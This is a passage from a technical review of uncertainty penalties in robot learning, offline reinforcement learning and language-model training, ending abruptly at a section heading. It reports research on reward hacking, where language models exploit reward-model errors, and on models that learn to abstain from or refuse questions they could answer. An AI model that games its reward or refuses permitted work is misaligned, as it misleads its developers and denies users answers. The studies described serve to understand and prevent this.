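Mani and colleagues also tested applying the pessimism to the critic alone, the actor alone, and both. Applying it only to the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes raised the cost. The critic's training error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so making the critic robust does not make it cautious. Applying it only to the actor clearly reduced the rate of safety costs in two navigation tasks. Applying it to both gave the best combination of safety and reward.

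The method doesn't need a safe policy. However, because the agent starts with random behaviour and nothing checks its individual actions, the method can make harm rarer during training but cannot keep it within a limit from the first episode.

### Good regions that the agent cannot reach

Keeping exploration inside a safe set can make learning very slow. ActSafe's theoretical version adds a policy only if it is close enough to one already in the set. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps, the harm at each step is at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all rates of change are 1. If a safe policy's total harm is 10 below the limit, the formula of As and colleagues allows a new policy to differ from it by only about 0.0001 in every action. The set can expand once per episode, so shifting every action by 1 would take about 10,000 episodes. The practical version doesn't calculate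 the set this way and loses the guarantee.

The set may also stop growing before it contains the best policy. Suppose a robot safely passes a pillar on the left, but passing on the right would also be safe, and shorter. If the robot gradually changes its steering from left to right, it will at some point drive straight into the pillar, so it cannot reach the right-hand route through these small changes safely. It needs another way to connect the two routes, such as stopping in front of the pillar and then turning right. If there is none, exploring the left side further will not help unless the robot learns enough about its own steering to predict reliably what will happen on the right.

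SOOPER can make larger changes because it checks what would happen after a handover, not how similar two policies are. The paper proves that SOOPER's average loss compared with the best policy within the budget shrinks over time. The proof assumes that the safe policy is random enough to give every possible action some chance of occurring. This assumption is probably how the theory avoids permanently closed regions. However, a routine that always brakes would not meet it, and a safe policy that occasionally takes every possible action may be hard to find near a cliff.

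The bound on the loss is also weak. Over N episodes, it grows in proportion to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about its environment from that much data. The average loss per episode is certain to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which is less than 4 after 10,000 episodes. In a complicated environment, Γ may grow faster, and the bound then doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find the best safe policy.

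## Uncertainty penalties when the data are fixed

An agent that learns by acting misses information when it avoids an unfamiliar action, but an offline reinforcement learning agent misses none because it tries no actions during training. Overestimating an action's value also does more harm offline, because the agent cannot correct the error by trying the action. Both differences favour pessimism, and most offline methods either penalise uncertainty or keep the agent near its data in some other way.

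### Errors that no trial corrects

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value often picks one whose estimate is too high, and the error carries over to the values of earlier states. If this adds 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An online agent would act on the inflated values, collect less reward than it expected and lower them, but an offline agent can't correct them this way because its data are fixed. Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that the agent can end up most confident about actions that nobody tried.

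In *PEBL*, Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021) describe value estimates that rise until training breaks down. This happens most often when the dataset is small or comes from an expert, because such data cover few actions. They note that taking the lower of two value estimates, a common remedy in online learning, does not fix errors that come from missing data.

An agent can also overrate an action that is in the data, like the bandit arm that happened to pay out on its only two pulls. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separates estimation errors along the learned policy's path from those along the best policy's path. The first kind causes the avoidable damage, because those errors partly determined which path the agent chose.

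Now suppose the agent subtracts from each value update a reliable upper bound, U, on the error. The remaining error then lies between 0 and 2U and can only make an action look worse than it is. The loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the discounted sum of U along the best policy's path. If U is 0.01 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the loss is at most 2. As in the bandit argument from Jiang and Xie, this guarantee is strong only if the data cover the best behaviour well.

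### Training inside a penalised model

In model-based offline learning, the agent practises in a model that it has learned from the dataset. Each simulated step earns

penalised reward = r − λu

where r is the predicted reward and u is the model's uncertainty. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The designers train an ensemble of networks on the dataset to predict what follows each action.
2. They start simulated runs from states in the dataset. The current policy chooses the actions and the ensemble predicts the results.
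3. They calculate u at every simulated step, usually from the ensemble's disagreement, and subtract λu from the reward.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy on the penalised rewards, and the process returns to step 2.

Li and colleagues trained the ANYmal D walking policy this way, using 6 million recorded transitions, or about 33 hours of movement. Each round simulated 4,096 robots for 100 steps, and training could last 2,500 rounds. That gives the policy up to about a billion simulated steps, or 237 days of movement, in which to exploit the model's mistakes.

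The method goes back to *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimisation. Its main theorem guarantees that the learned policy can do as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small enough. The theorem assumes that u is a valid measure of the model's error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), however, the original experiments used only a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, based on the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicted. This measure may not be valid, because it need not rise in unfamiliar situations. Later researchers tried other ensemble-based measures in MOPO.

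### The methods of 2020 and their successors

MOReL, another method from 2020, builds a pessimistic copy of the environment that discourages the agent from leaving the regions its data cover, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from the same year, lowers the estimated values of actions in general during training and raises those of actions in the dataset. It needs no model or uncertainty estimate. Smit and colleagues point out that CQL therefore uses how common an action is as a stand-in for how much the agent knows about it, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

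MOPO and CQL now serve mainly as baselines. The usual test is D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares average scores on 12 D4RL datasets for running, hopping and walking.

| Method | Source of caution | Average score |
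|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lower values for actions outside the data | 61.6 |
| MOPO | Penalty on the model's uncertainty | 70.3 |
| SUMO | Penalty based on a nearest-neighbour search | 81.5 |
| VIPO | Penalty on inconsistent value estimates | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY | No penalty | 80.1 |

SUMO and VIPO keep the penalty but change what it measures. This improves scores more on some datasets than on others. With data from a partly trained one-legged hopper, for example, MOPO scores 62.8 and VIPO scores 107.7. The main evidence that an offline agent can do without a penalty is the score of NEUBAY, which is Ni and colleagues' own method.

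### Too small a penalty, and too large

The invented figures below show how λ changes what a walking robot learns. The leap works only in the model and would make the real robot fall.

| Behaviour | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 (chosen) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −17.5 |
| Slightly faster walk | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 (chosen) | 0.7 | −1.7 |
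| Walk from the data | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 (chosen) | 0.0 |
| Standing still | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.1 (chosen) |

With no penalty, the robot learns the leap. A moderate penalty lets it improve on the behavior in the data, and a larger one makes it copy that behavior. If the penalty is larger still, the robot chooses the actions whose outcomes the model predicts most accurately, even if they achieve almost nothing.

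Li and colleagues trained a walking robot on data from an expert policy. The robot exploited the model's errors when the penalty was too small, and often stood still or made small, ineffective movements when it was too large. It learned to walk well with λ at 1.

With some methods, a very large penalty leads to imitation, which is how researchers often describe this limit. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, penalise a plan for its distance from the data, and note that their planner can imitate demonstrations if the reward is set to zero. An imitator can do only about as well as whoever produced the data, which is fine if that was an expert. Li and colleagues' robot, however, had expert data but stood still, probably because standing is easier to predict than walking. A penalty on disagreement favours the most predictable behaviour, which may not be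 the most common in the data.

*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it, although in theory a well-tuned penalty should only ever improve on the policy that produced the data. The effect described above may contribute to this problem.

The policy can also exploit errors in u. Suh and colleagues show that an ensemble's networks may give similar predictions by chance at points far from the data, and an optimiser that follows the slope of their disagreement can get stuck there. The risk is greatest early in training, when the networks have learned little. Deng and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. They reduce this term towards zero as training continues, so the agent first imitates the data and then moves away from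 it once its uncertainty estimates have improved.

A September 2026 study by Zymla and colleagues repeated the ANYmal D experiment with a new world model and a dataset that ranged from random movement to skilled walking. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered both the reward and the uncertainty, and it narrowed the gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward the policy earned in a physics simulator.

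With a narrower gap, designers can better trust the model's forecast of how the policy will perform, but the policy isn't necessarily better. A robot that stands still could have almost no gap. To choose λ, designers need to know how much reward the policy earns outside the model, which a purely offline method cannot measure.

### Penalising fewer actions

A uniform penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions that would have been good. Two methods from 2026 try to place the penalty more precisely.

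Wanjari's method, published in February, bases its penalty on distance instead of ensemble disagreement. For each state-action pair in the dataset, it calculates the average distance to the pair's ten nearest neighbors. The 30% of pairs with the smallest averages get no penalty. For the rest, the penalty grows slightly faster than the distance beyond that cutoff. It is 1.25 times the basic weight at one unit beyond the cutoff and 6.8 times at four units. Because the dataset never changes, the method can calculate every penalty before training.

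Wanjari calls this geometric pessimism and adds it to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from actions in the dataset. The penalties therefore apply directly only to those actions, and they lower the values the agent learns for isolated examples.

The tests used "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything a robot recorded while it learned a moderately good policy. Each score is an average over five runs, and the number after the ± is the standard deviation.

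| Robot | IQL | IQL with geometric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 |
| Two-legged walker | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 |
| Two-legged runner | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 |

Only the hopper shows a clear gain, and it is slightly less than two standard errors. The gain also depends on the baseline, since Wang and colleagues list a score of 94.7 for ordinary IQL on the same hopper dataset, which would reduce it from 19 points to 4. The smaller variation between runs may matter more in practice, because someone who trains a single policy offline can't pick the best of five.

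Wanjari also trained a policy on hospital records of sepsis treatment, with 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. Near the end of treatment, the policy's choices matched the clinicians' 86% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary IQL. Over the whole treatment, they matched less often than ordinary IQL's, 64% compared with 69%. The policy's value estimates were higher for its own choices than for the clinicians', which was not true of ordinary IQL. This is weak evidence that patients would do better, because offline learning tends to inflate such estimates.

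Wang and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, favours some unfamiliar actions and penalises others. It detects an unfamiliar action from the error of a diffusion model. A second model then predicts the state the action would lead to. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action would reach, the action gets a bonus. Otherwise, the method pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible in the task.

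On nine D4RL datasets, the method averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 93.0 for A2PR, the next best method. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that penalised all unfamiliar actions alike. It averaged 91.6, so better treatment of good unfamiliar actions accounts for only 1.6 points of the 15.6-point lead over CQL. Selectivity helped most on the runner's medium-replay data, where it raised the score from 58.8 to 63.0.

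Selective penalties are also risky, because the agent has to predict the result of an action that is missing from its data. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar, safe state, as it did for Seo and colleagues' simulated car, a method that checks only the predicted state could reward a dangerous action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's accuracy.

### Learning offline without a penalty

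Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need pessimism. In their example, the data show that one slot machine pays out half the time but include nothing about a second machine. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second machine, so an agent with a heavy enough penalty always plays the first. Their agent instead prepares for many possible payouts from the second machine. It remembers what has happened since it began to play, so it can try the second machine briefly and then keep playing whichever is better.

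Suppose the trial takes ten plays out of a hundred. Compared with the cautious agent, the agent that tries the second machine loses about 3 if that machine pays out 20% of the time and gains about 30 if it pays out 80% of the time.

NEUBAY applies this idea to robots. It trains 100 models and uses one for each simulated run, so each run takes place in one consistent possible world. The policy has a memory and learns to maximise its average reward across these worlds. The method uses uncertainty only to end a simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

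Ni and colleagues found that long simulated runs hold down overestimates when there is no penalty. After a run of H steps, the agent adds the estimated value of the final state, discounted by 0.99 to the power H, so an overestimate of that value shrinks to 95% of its size after 5 steps and 8% after 256. Runs of several hundred steps were common in their experiments. When they ended runs earlier by setting a stricter uncertainty limit, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the agent relied more on its inflated values.

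NEUBAY's performance relative to other methods depends on the dataset. On low-quality data, such as random movement, it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets. On moderately good data, it was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with reasonable variety, but on only 3 of 15 that cover a narrow range of behaviour. The best conservative methods still had higher average scores, with 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, and 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL, a similar collection with narrower data. The gap was much larger in mazes, at 64.9 to 28.8.

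Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method and changed nothing else. They scaled it so that the penalty for a step of average uncertainty is λ.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (three tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
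| Mazes (four tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties clearly lowered the average score, though the comparison somewhat favours λ = 0 because the researchers had tuned the other settings without a penalty. The effect also varied widely between datasets. With a suitable λ, the score for the partly trained hopper rose from 54.2 to 105.8, but each dataset that benefited needed a different λ. The researchers tuned their settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is usual in this field but impossible for a hospital that has only its records.

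These results show that offline learning doesn't always need a penalty, but they don't show whether it needs one where failures are serious. The scores measure only reward, and an agent that adapts after deployment explores on the real system. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses.

### The first steps online

An agent that goes online after offline training can test its estimates, but it does little testing if its policy is pessimistic. In the example of the two slot machines, the heavily penalised agent keeps earning about 0.5 per play, the level that its data support, however good the other machine is. This continues unless its designers reduce the penalty or add exploration.

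Reducing the penalty can temporarily lower performance. Suppose a robot's usual walk is worth 10 and a clumsy one is worth 6, but heavy pessimism during offline training has left their estimates at 4 and 3. The robot starts with the usual walk. If it then tries the clumsy one and corrects that estimate to 6 before correcting the other, it switches to the clumsy walk, and its performance drops from 10 to 6 even though the new estimate is accurate. It recovers only when it tries the usual walk again. Designers can avoid this drop by keeping each estimate from falling below the return recorded for that behaviour in the data.

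Adapting in the first steps does not always help much. Ni and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no memory and so could not adapt to what it had just experienced. In the mazes, memory raised the average score from 1.3 to 43.2. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, it raised the score only from 75.8 to 80.1, and on NeoRL the agent without memory scored slightly higher, at 66.8 against 64.7.

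If early mistakes would be harmful, designers can keep the pessimistic policy as a backup while a second policy explores, as in SOOPER's work with a model race car.

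## Uncertainty penalties in the training of language models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. They fit the reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then keep it fixed, so the language model learns from a fixed source, much as an offline agent learns from a dataset that never grows. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, and a penalty term, the anchor, penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour.

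A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those people compared to train it. Training the language model favours whatever scores highest, including unusual answers whose scores are too high. Since nobody corrects the scores, the language model can keep moving towards such answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a language model on an ordinary reward model and found that its answers improved for about 600 steps and then got worse.

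### Three scores for each answer

Suppose the developers train three reward models. The models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. All three score answer C, a stock refusal, at 1.0. B has the highest mean, but the standard deviation of its scores is 1.22, compared with 0.08 for A and 0 for C. The table shows each mean minus λ standard deviations.

| λ | A | B | C | Highest |
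|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.44 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.00 | A and B |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.00 | A |
| 10 | 1.18 | −9.75 | 1.00 | A |
| 20 | 0.37 | −21.99 | 1.00 | C |

When λ is above about 0.44, the answer on which the reward models agree scores higher than the one with the higher mean. Above about 12, the stock refusal scores highest, much as standing still did for Li and colleagues' walking robot.

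A penalty based on disagreement between reward models works only if the models disagree about bad answers. If developers train the models on the same comparisons, the models may share a mistake, such as scoring long answers too highly, and the penalty will not correct it.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Sun and colleagues avoid the cost of an ensemble by training a single model that gives each answer a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. They measure an answer's uncertainty, u, by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, on average. For two answers with the same σ and means that differ by d, the overlap is

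exp(−d²/8σ²)

If the means differ by 2, the overlap is 0.14 when σ is 0.5 and 0.88 when σ is 2. During training, the language model receives a reward of μ − λu.

Like predicted variance, this measure may not rise for unfamiliar inputs. In Sun and colleagues' tests it was higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, while the uncertainty of an ensemble of five reward models was about the same for all of them. The measure also rose when the researchers reversed some of the human preferences in the training data, so it includes aleatoric uncertainty. An answer with an unusually high mean overlaps little with the others, so its penalty is small even if the high score is a mistake.

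The language model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, and the reward model was based on Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. A third model compared each of the language model's answers with GPT-4o's and picked the better one. Before training, the language model won 14.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward used in training | Steps until best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
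| Ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five reward models | 896 | 47.0% |
| Mean of five minus half their variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method, λ = 10 | 960 | 54.7% |

With λ at 0, the results were close to those of the ordinary reward model. With λ at 50, the language model failed to explore and did not learn a stable strategy. Since u lies between 0 and 1, a λ of 50 can subtract up to 50 from a reward, which may outweigh any difference in quality. A λ of 10 was clearly the best of the three settings, but they are too far apart to show how carefully developers would have to tune λ.

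The ensembles delayed the decline but did not raise the best win rate much, so delaying reward hacking does not guarantee better answers. The win rates come without margins of error, and the models are small by current standards.

Sun and colleagues also give two examples in which the language model trained with the ordinary reward model refused harmless questions that their own model answered. In these examples, the reward model seems to have overrated cautious-sounding answers, and penalising uncertainty made the language model less cautious towards its users.

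### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the value of an action by its uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. The score is

value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

where σ₁ is the disagreement among five value estimates and σ₂ is the disagreement among three simulated people who rate the action. With λ at 2 and both weights at 0.5, as in the experiments, the divisor is 1 + σ₁ + σ₂. An action worth 4 with spreads of 0.5 and 1 scores 1.6.

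The method is meant for training with human feedback, but Singha tested it on small grid worlds and two simulated walking robots, without a language model. In the grids, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while trap squares give 4 on every visit, so an agent can collect more by returning to a trap than by finishing. In the last 100 training episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, an ordinary agent made 4,290 trap visits and the discounting agent made 274, a drop of 93.6%. An agent using conservative Q-learning, which penalises rare actions, made 4,367. That penalty doesn't help here because an agent that keeps visiting a trap has plenty of data about it.

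Part of the gain came from the test's design. Singha gave one of the simulated raters noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the raters disagreed more at the traps. Real raters may all approve of the same bad answer. On the smallest grid, using only the disagreement among value estimates still reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4. Using only the raters' disagreement reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to almost none.

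Caution slowed the agent's learning on the smallest grid, where it held back until about episode 400 of 500 and training took two to three times as much computation as with a single value estimate. On the largest grid its average reward was 1.23, which Singha attributes to avoiding the traps, but an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned more than 8. The average rewards of all five agents in this comparison equal 4 for each trap visit minus 0.1 for each other step of a 100-step episode, with nothing for the goal. This suggests the discounting agent avoided most of the traps but never finished the task.

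The results on the smallest grid are also inconsistent. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the reward the agent observed and the true reward, but the reported averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

Division causes a further problem with language models. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from every score leaves its predictions unchanged. In the example with three reward models, A and B would then have means of −3 and −2.5. Dividing by 1 plus the standard deviation gives −2.77 for A and −1.12 for B. This increases B's lead, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 brings it closer to zero. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive value. Subtracting a penalty gives the same ranking whatever constant is added to every score.

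### Rewards for confidence

Training can also reward a language model for being sure of its answer. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B to search biomedical databases and summarise what it found. The agent earned a reward for running code correctly and up to 4 points for relevant facts, rising in proportion to their number until it reached the maximum at 20 facts. It also earned a confidence reward equal to the typical probability it gave to each word of its summary.

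An agent can earn the confidence reward without exploring by writing a short, predictable summary. Stoisser and colleagues therefore compared five schedules for the weight on confidence over 100 training steps. These are the results on the larger of two databases, which has more than 2,000 tables.

| Weight on confidence | Claims per summary | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 27% | 27% |
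| 1/3 throughout | 4.5 | 64% | 30% |
| None for 50 steps, then 1/3 | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 at every tenth step, otherwise none | 8.3 | 75% | 55% |
| Up to 2, depending on the facts found | 9.3 | 90% | 78% |

Some reward for confidence clearly helped, since almost three quarters of the claims were wrong without it. The fixed weight produced the lowest uncertainty scores of all the schedules but also the fewest claims. Delaying the same weight by 50 steps raised the share of useful claims from 30% to 50% on one database and from 25% to 41% on the other. This is the cleanest comparison in the table, although the delay also halved the total weight. A run with the confidence reward only in the first half of training would help to separate the effect of timing from that of total weight.

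The last schedule depends on the number of facts in each attempt, not directly on time. Its weight is 2 at 10 facts, but about 0.09 at 5 or 15. For an agent with a confidence of 0.8, the fact and confidence rewards together total 1.07 for 5 facts, 3.6 for 10 and 3.07 for 15. The schedule therefore rewards the agent for stopping at about 10 facts, and the agent's summaries contained 9.3 and 10.5 claims on the two databases. Some of the schedule's success may come from setting a sensible target length.

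The figures in the last row also match what Stoisser and colleagues report after a final filter, which withholds summaries when the agent is too uncertain. Before filtering, 84% of claims were correct. If the other rows are unfiltered, comparing results before filtering cuts this schedule's lead over the next best from 15 percentage points to 9, and from 16 to 4 on the second database. In a separate comparison of filter settings, 78% of the agent's claims were useful when it answered 70% of its tasks, and 72% were useful when it answered 95%.

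### Rewards for not answering

A language model has no speed to reduce. When it is unsure, it can abstain, stop partway through an answer or ask for more information. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − c(1 − q) on average, so it should answer only when

q > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 82% when c is 4.5. Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. In a version described in *TIAR* (2026), the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, the model should answer only when q is greater than t.

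A model that learns by trial and error may not settle at this threshold. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training two models on factual questions: a three-way reward of 1, 0 or −1, a reward for right answers only, and the paper's own method, also called KARL. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
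| Llama-3.1-8B | None, told to abstain if unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| | Right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| | Three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, told to abstain if unsure | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| | Right answers only | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| | Three-way reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

The three-way reward greatly reduced false answers, but some of the refusals were unnecessary. The Qwen model trained with this reward abstained on 83% of the questions, while the version trained only on right answers got 63% wrong. So on at least 20% of all questions, the first model abstained and the other version answered correctly. For Llama, the same calculation gives at least 10%.

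In some runs the model came to abstain on every question, as Llama quickly did when Gao and colleagues trained it on batches of 64 questions. Their training method generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in these groups abstaining always scores above average. Once all the answers are abstentions, they score the same and the model has nothing to learn from.

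KARL sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question, based on a group of sampled answers. If at least one answer in the group is right, the model loses 1 for abstaining, as it would for a wrong answer. If none is right, it gains 1 for abstaining. In the first stage of training, half the questions reward only right answers, so that the model learns which questions it can answer before it learns to abstain. Without these questions, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%. When every question in the first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining and did not relearn it in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce.

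Whether KARL is better than the three-way reward depends on how harmful wrong answers are. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. For Qwen, the limit is about 0.75 times. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models using a reliability score that penalises frequent abstention, but the three-way reward did better on Qwen when right and wrong answers were weighted equally.

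*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes another adjustable reward, this one for agents that search for information. The reward for refusing to answer is higher when the model's estimated chance of being right is lower. The method lowers this reward towards −1 if the model refuses far too often during training, and raises it towards 1 if the model refuses far too rarely.

### A collapse within ten steps

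Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can stop answering even questions it knows. They assume that the model answers with probability p and that training adjusts an internal number, which the logistic function turns into p. Adjusting this number changes the average reward in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.008 when p is 0.008. The pull of the anchor contains the same factor. When the model has almost stopped answering, both the reward for easy questions and the anchor are therefore too weak to make it answer more often again.

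The penalty also makes the model answer fewer easy questions, because the model uses many of the same parameters for all questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 2, so answering an easy question earns 0.85 on average and answering a hard one loses 1.85. A model that answers everything averages −0.5, one that answers nothing averages 0, and one that answers only the easy questions would average about 0.43. Training first makes the model less likely to answer any question, before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart. The average reward rises from −0.5 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show progress.

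Che and colleagues built a training set with this property and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 questions that it answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

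In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model began more cautiously, with a 0.51 probability of answering. That probability also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, but its average reached only 0.65.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't measure how common it is. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses reward. They also required the first word of each response to signal an answer or a refusal, and free-form refusals may behave differently. *TIAR* cites an earlier study in which a three-way reward cut false answers by 19.1%. Che and colleagues suggest that such successes may come from training sets with fewer hard questions.

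Some training methods can also change the penalty without the designers noticing. Methods like the one Gao and colleagues used often divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven abstentions, the single answer then gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty c. Once abstentions dominate, a penalty of 4.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

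### Answering in training, abstaining in use

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence r between 0 and 1. It earns

2Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developers set a threshold and withhold answers with lower confidence. They can change it later without retraining.

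Without the first term, a model could score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. If it has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, the rest of the formula gives it 0.79 on average, but it would get 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With the first term, trying to answer correctly scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate wrong answer still scores 1.

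This training raised the smaller model's share of questions answered after the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended at 98% and 94%, again in one run. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

Robots such as Kahn and colleagues' drone can rarely train without caution because their crashes do real damage, whereas a language model's wrong answer to a practice question harms nobody. Abstaining also teaches a model less than slowing down teaches a drone, because a slow drone still detects whether it hits something, while a model that abstains gets no feedback on the answer it would have given. Developers therefore have good reason to leave caution out of training when they can grade practice answers safely. A language-model agent that deletes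 files or sends messages can do real damage, as the drone can, so it needs either a simulated environment or caution from the start.

A model can also be cautious partway through a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop at any word of its answer and receive a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The model maximises its reward by stopping when the expected reward from continuing is lower. It can therefore start a difficult problem and give up only if its reasoning goes badly. The anchor in this method covers only the words the model writes, so it does not limit how often the model quits.

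Asking a question differs from abstaining because the reply can improve the answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, abstaining scores 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. If a reply would raise the model's chance of being right from 60% to 90%, asking first scores 0.7 on average, compared with 0.2 for answering at once. If the reply would raise the chance only from 95% to 97%, the model should answer at once, which scores 0.90 on average, compared with 0.84 for asking first. The models that Gao and colleagues and Che and colleagues trained could only answer or abstain, so their results do not show whether a model would learn to ask only when the reply would help enough. A fixed reward for every question could lead to the same early collapse as a fixed reward for abstaining.

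## What caution costs after deployment

A robotaxi that stops unnecessarily blocks a lane, which is more disruptive than a language model wasting a little of someone's time with an unnecessary question. Designers therefore have to decide how uncertain a deployed system must be before it interrupts its work, and what it should do then.

### From an estimate to an intervention

The system switches to a fallback when its uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold. It slows down, stops, hands control to a simpler controller or a person, or asks a person a question and waits.

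The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. If it used the same threshold to enter and leave its cautious mode, a vehicle whose uncertainty estimate hovered near that threshold would keep braking and accelerating. Designers can set a lower threshold for leaving or average the estimate over several steps, although averaging delays the response to a real surprise.

Stopping can cause accidents. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many followed needless braking. But federal regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over hard braking that had led to several rear-end collisions. They closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

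### Ten unfamiliar cases in ten thousand

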